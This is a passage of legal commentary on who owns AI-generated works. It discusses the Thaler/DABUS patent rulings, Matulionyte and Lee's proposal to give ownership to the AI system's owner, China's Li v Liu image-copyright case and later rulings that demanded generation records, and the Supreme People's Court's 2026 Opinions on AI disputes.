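The barrister's commentary in NIPC Law's *Thaler v The Comptroller* (2020) agrees, describing the argument from owning and operating DABUS as the best that Thaler could offer, not as the judge's conclusion. Thaler had also relied on the British copyright rule on computer-generated works, but the judge rejected the analogy because copyright arises automatically, while somebody has to apply for a patent. Matulionyte and Lee then tried to take an ownership rule from patent law and apply it to copyright, although the court had refused to recognise that rule for patents.

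Smith J concluded that ownership was not enough to transfer the invention, so he had no need to discuss control. He wrote in a footnote that if, "contrary to my conclusion", ownership were enough, it would be necessary to say which forms of ownership or control would suffice. Matulionyte and Lee quote this footnote but misread it as meaning that the judge generally accepted the owner's claim and left only the role of control for later.

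Their abstract is more careful, saying only that an owner can "possibly" claim the patent. Smith J said that it would not be improper for the owner or controller of an AI system to argue that he was the "actual deviser" of the invention, but did not say whether the argument would succeed. An owner who won that way would get the patent as its inventor, since owning the machine would not be enough by itself.

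### The fruit-tree argument on appeal

The Court of Appeal dismissed Thaler's appeal on 21 September 2021, nearly five months before Matulionyte and Lee published their article. They say in a footnote that the decision did not specifically address whether Thaler could be both inventor and owner. The court did address the fruit-tree argument, however. Lord Justice Arnold explained that the owner of a tangible thing can usually keep exclusive possession of what it produces. An invention is different because any number of people can use it at once, as they can a written article.

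Arnold LJ also discussed a copyright example in which A takes a digital photograph with B's camera. A may own the copyright, but B does not. This is a direct objection to the AI-owner rule as a statement of existing law.

Thaler lost again in the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023). Lord Kitchin, who had decided *Nova* as a High Court judge, wrote for a unanimous court. He held that accession, the doctrine behind the fruit-tree argument, applies to new tangible property that existing tangible property produces, and he saw no principled basis for extending it to ideas from a machine. The ruling is about patents, so it does not decide who owns a machine-written article. Under British copyright law, that depends on who made the arrangements necessary to create the article. The AI system's owner may have made them,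 but ownership of the system doesn't prove this.

Lord Kitchin added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Two days later Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor in a related application, but he still maintained that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously. The High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) describes the patent office's refusal to accept this change, and IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) reports that Thaler lost his appeal. An owner who claims to be the inventor from the start may do better, since the office's lawyer had told the Supreme Court that the office would not have objected to such a form.

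An Australian judgment of July 2021 would have been a better precedent for Matulionyte and Lee. Justice Beach held that Thaler, as the owner of the AI system DABUS, had the clearest claim to its inventions, but a larger bench later reversed the decision, according to The Artificial Inventor Project, which brings Thaler's cases. China's patent office rejected Thaler's application, and his appeal was still pending in March 2026.

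A legislature could still adopt the AI-owner rule as policy. Britain once had something like it for photographs. Arnold LJ noted that the Copyright Act 1956 gave copyright to the owner of the film, who might not own the camera. Britain's Supreme Court treated the patenting of machine-made inventions as a policy question that it did not have to decide. A Chinese judge in a case like *Feilin*, however, could not give Wolters Kluwer the copyright in the analysis merely because it owned the database, since under Chinese law copyright starts with an author.

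## Li v Liu and the rulings that followed

In *Feilin*, the Beijing Internet Court found no author for a text that software had produced from one keyword. Four years later, in *Li v Liu*, the same court recognized the user of a generative AI model as the author of an image the model had produced.

### How Li made the image

On 24 February 2023 the plaintiff, Li, used Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written prompts into pictures, to make a photograph-style close-up of a young woman at dusk. Two days later he posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu. On 2 March a blogger named Liu used the image on Baijiahao to illustrate her poetry, according to China Justice Observer's *Landmark Ruling* (2024). Her copy lacked Li's watermark and gave no source. Li sued for infringement of his right to be named as author and his right to make the image available online. Lin (2025), in *Protecting AI-Generated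 Images as Works of Fine Art in China*, calls the judgment of 27 November 2023 the first in China on the copyrightability and authorship of AI-generated images.

Li's method was important to the outcome, and the court described it in detail in *Li v. Liu* (2023). He first chose a base model and some smaller add-on models that adjust its style. His prompts described the woman's face, hair and clothes, the outdoor setting, and photographic effects such as film grain and evening light. His negative prompts listed what the picture should not contain, such as a cartoon style. He then set numerical parameters, including the image size and the random seed, which fixes the noise the model starts from. After seeing a first picture, he changed the weight of an add-on model, tried another seed, and added prompts about the woman's expression and pose.

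At the hearing, the court checked what these choices did. It found that changing individual prompts or parameters produced a different image.

### The four conditions

The court considered the four conditions for a work in turn. The image easily met two of them, belonging to the field of art and having a form of expression, because it looked like an ordinary photograph or painting.

The third condition was intellectual achievement. In its summary of the case in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the Beijing Internet Court wrote that Li contributed intellectual effort throughout the process, from conceiving the picture to selecting the final version. The Nanshan court had similarly refused to limit creation to the two minutes Dreamwriter spent writing, but it had to rely on general choices about templates and data, whereas Li made his choices for this one picture.

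The court found the image original because it differed identifiably from earlier works and reflected Li's selection and arrangement. His prompts determined elements such as the woman and how she appeared, while his parameters affected the composition. His revisions showed aesthetic choice and personal judgment. With no evidence to the contrary, the court also accepted that Li had made the image independently. It classified the image as a work of fine art.

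The point about revisions is probably the best part of this reasoning. A person who types a prompt and accepts whatever appears has mostly made a request. Li looked at a result, decided what was wrong with it and tried to correct it, which is closer to how people usually make pictures. Changing the seed is the least convincing of his revisions, since nobody can tell from the number what the new picture will look like, so Li could only try one and decide whether he liked the result.

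### Why the user was the author

The model could not be an author under Chinese law. The court also ruled out the model's maker because it had not intended to create this picture, decided its content in advance or taken part in generating it. In the court's view, the maker had only produced a creative tool. The court therefore recognized Li, whose choices had made the image original, as the author.

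The court also noted that the maker claimed no rights in the output under its licence, though the licence made users responsible for the output and prohibited certain uses. The maker's disclaimer removed a possible competing claim, but it was not the reason Li was the author.

Li had asked for 5,000 yuan, according to Costigan's *Copyrighting, Right*, and the court awarded him 500. It also ordered Liu to apologise publicly and pay 50 yuan in court costs, The Decoder reports in *Beijing internet court grants copyright to AI-generated image*.

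Policy influenced the result too. Zhu Ge, the presiding judge, told an audience at the University of Hong Kong in January 2024 that recognising users as authors would encourage them to create more with AI. SCMP's *Why a Chinese court's landmark decision recognising the copyright* also quotes Zhu as saying that refusing to treat any AI-made content as art would "deal a blow to the industry". Lee's 2019 remark that AI had attracted huge investment without intellectual property protection is a fair reply to the second argument but not to the first, because the people who make pictures with a model are not the people who invest in building it.

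### Applying the 2022 article

Lee does not appear to have published any substantial comment on *Li v Liu*, so applying the criteria in Matulionyte and Lee's 2022 article to the case is an inference rather than a report of Lee's view.

Their objection to the user in *Feilin* does not apply to Li, who did far more than type one word, and more of that work concerned how the result would look. Their black-box objection to developers still holds, and the Beijing court rejected the maker of Stable Diffusion for much the same reason. If contribution decides ownership, their criteria favor Li.

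Their own AI-owner rule, however, would give Li's image to the system's owner by default. Since the maker of Stable Diffusion had disclaimed any rights in the output, the rule also seems to favour Li. But disclaiming rights does not obviously transfer them to somebody else. Chinese law requires a written contract to transfer copyright, such as the one between the two Tencent companies. If the maker had owned Li's image and declined to enforce its rights, Liu could have argued that Li had no rights to sue over. A court would have to interpret the licence, and would probably read it generously to avoid that result.

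It is also unclear who the owner would be. Li combined a base model with add-on models, which different people can make and license. Matulionyte and Lee expected their rule to spare courts from comparing contributions, but here a court could have to examine several licences instead. The Beijing court had a simpler task because only one person had worked on this picture.

### Are prompts only ideas?

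Copyright protects expression, not ideas, so a critic of *Li v Liu* can argue that Li supplied only the idea of a young woman in evening light, while the model supplied the expression, including the exact face, hair and shadows. If Li had sent the same words to a painter, the painter would have been the author. The random seed strengthens this argument, because the same prompts with a different seed produce a different picture, so the prompts cannot have determined the details.

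Several Chinese scholars object on related grounds. Ma (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, reports their argument that only humans can be authors and that AI-generated content is clearly not a human creation. Wan and Li (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, make a more careful argument about causation. They argue that the machine makes the link between a person's creative act and the result less direct, so a court has to examine the machine's contribution to measure the person's. They add that elaborate instructions do not necessarily point to a stable result or establish originality, which directly challenges any reading of *Li v Liu* in which a long enough prompt is enough for copyright.

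The court compared the model with ordinary tools. A camera saves the photographer from having to draw, and a modern phone also makes many of the technical decisions, but a photograph can still be a work if it reflects the photographer's original input. The court distinguished the model from a painter because a painter has a will of their own, while a model has no free will and is not a legal subject. It concluded that a person who generates an image with a model is still using a tool.

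This only partly answers the painter example. It explains why the model is not a competing author, but it doesn't establish that the user is the author. The same court had held in *Feilin* that a text could be original and have no author. The camera comparison is also imperfect, because a photographer usually sees the scene before pressing the button, while Li saw his picture only after the model had made it.

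A better answer relies on what Li did after he had a first picture. He could then compare real images and keep or change what he saw, rather than choosing only in the abstract. Photographers also take many shots and discard most of them. As in the hot-air balloon case, human influence on the expression seems to be enough. *Li v Liu* is defensible on that standard, though the influence must be real and proved.

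The objection is still a reason to limit Li's copyright if the model determined many of the details. Another user who prompts for a young woman at dusk should then be free to publish the result. Liu had copied the image itself, so the court did not have to decide how different another picture must be to avoid infringement.

### From generosity to proof

In 2024 the Changshu People's Court in Jiangsu followed the Beijing judges and protected an image of a half-heart on a waterfront, which a man named Lin had made with Midjourney and then edited. Lin had refined his prompts several times and could show how he had done so. The court held that his copyright covered the picture but not the general idea of building a half-heart beside water. Ma notes that the court effectively treated Midjourney like a typical drawing tool. He also cautions that this court and the Beijing Internet Court are both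 at the lowest level, so their rulings do not necessarily represent wider judicial practice.

Later claimants had more difficulty securing copyright protection. In a case that became public in 2025, the Zhangjiagang People's Court, also in Jiangsu, considered Midjourney pictures of transparent plastic children's chairs with backs like butterfly wings. The designer, Feng, had posted the pictures online, and a manufacturer had sold similar chairs. Feng could not produce the original record of how the pictures were made or recreate them, and the court refused to treat them as works.

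The lawyers Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, describe a general tightening of this kind. Claimants now need records that prove individual aesthetic choices and a substantive creative contribution. Their claim to authorship is weaker if they lack these records or if the same prompts do not reproduce the same output.

It is sensible for courts to ask for records, because only the user knows how much work went into a picture, and the user has an obvious reason to exaggerate. Asking the user to reproduce the picture is a worse test, because the result depends partly on how the software works. A user who runs Stable Diffusion at home and notes the seed and other settings can usually regenerate an image exactly, even if making it took little thought. Someone who spends a week refining a picture on a commercial service may be unable to do so because the provider has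 updated the model. A court should therefore be cautious about treating a failed attempt as proof that the user made no creative choices.

In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim because the plaintiff had not provided complete generation records. It evidently was not abandoning *Li v Liu*, which it placed first among its typical AI cases that same month. The two decisions are consistent if users can be authors but have to prove it. According to SLW's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, the court advised creators to keep detailed records as the basis for asserting their rights. Newsgd's *Guangdong court sets standards for AI copyright* reports that the Guangdong High People's Court similarly requires judges in the province to assess the human creative input in AI-generated content and examine the evidence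 rigorously.

In November 2025 the Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai came closest to adopting the objection about ideas when it held that unstructured prompts in the form of a list are mere ideas and not original expression. The ruling doesn't contradict *Li v Liu*, because the Huangpu plaintiff claimed copyright in the prompts themselves, which somebody else had reused, and not in a picture. Li's prompts were also largely a list of descriptive terms, and he might well have lost if he had sued someone for copying them. But he claimed copyright in an image that he had reached through prompts, settings and revisions together. A defendant in a future image case can still cite Huangpu to argue that a list of terms alone contributes only ideas to the picture.

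These rulings support Matulionyte and Lee's worry that deciding ownership by contribution is burdensome. A user may have to save every prompt and setting to win a few hundred yuan, and a judge then has to go through them. The AI-owner rule would not have saved much of this effort, however, because the courts were examining the user's contribution to decide whether there was a work at all.

### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

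On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on disputes involving AI, its first document setting out rules for such cases. Five of the 24 articles concern intellectual property (Supreme People's Court, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a judicial policy document, not a formal interpretation of a statute. They create no new law but carry considerable authority in practice.

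The Opinions contain no rule on whether AI-generated content can have copyright. Meng (2026), in *最高法发布重要《意见》*, reports that Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said at the press conference that views on the question had differed greatly during drafting and that understanding still needed to deepen. The court left open the question of using copyrighted works to train models for the same reason.

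The drafters gave more detail in a commentary they published the same day. According to An (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, they wrote that a work must be a human creation, be original and have some form of expression, and that scholars and practitioners disagree about whether AI output can meet these conditions. They also wrote that no country had yet made a rule on this, which is hard to reconcile with the British provision on computer-generated works, unless they meant generative AI specifically.

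For now, lower courts will look to individual cases for guidance. The drafting group told the court's adjudication committee that it planned to use reference cases and answers to judges' legal questions on an online platform, and to make a clear rule when conditions are right. The committee approved, according to the People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). *Li v Liu* therefore remains influential, but another court may decline to follow it.

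The Opinions do cover AI output that infringes somebody else's copyright. Under Article 12, courts should weigh the type of service, the source of the training data, how far each party took part, the precautions they took and what they earned. Nobody escapes liability merely because a machine generated the material. Li Jian added that users infringe if they know, or should know, of an earlier work and generate something substantially similar without a defence such as fair use. Chinese judges therefore have to compare the parties' contributions when deciding who is liable, even if they never do so when deciding who owns the output.

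The Opinions also don't support the AI-owner rule in the field from which Matulionyte and Lee borrowed it. They do establish that when someone uses AI to make an invention, the inventor is the natural person who made a creative contribution to its substantive features, so owning the system is not enough. A similar copyright rule would favour users like Li and exclude both an owner who contributed nothing and a user who typed a single keyword.

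Matulionyte and Lee's question about ownership is still on the political agenda. The Supreme People's Court's announcement cites the national five-year plan, which calls for exploring rules on who owns AI-generated products and on the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users.
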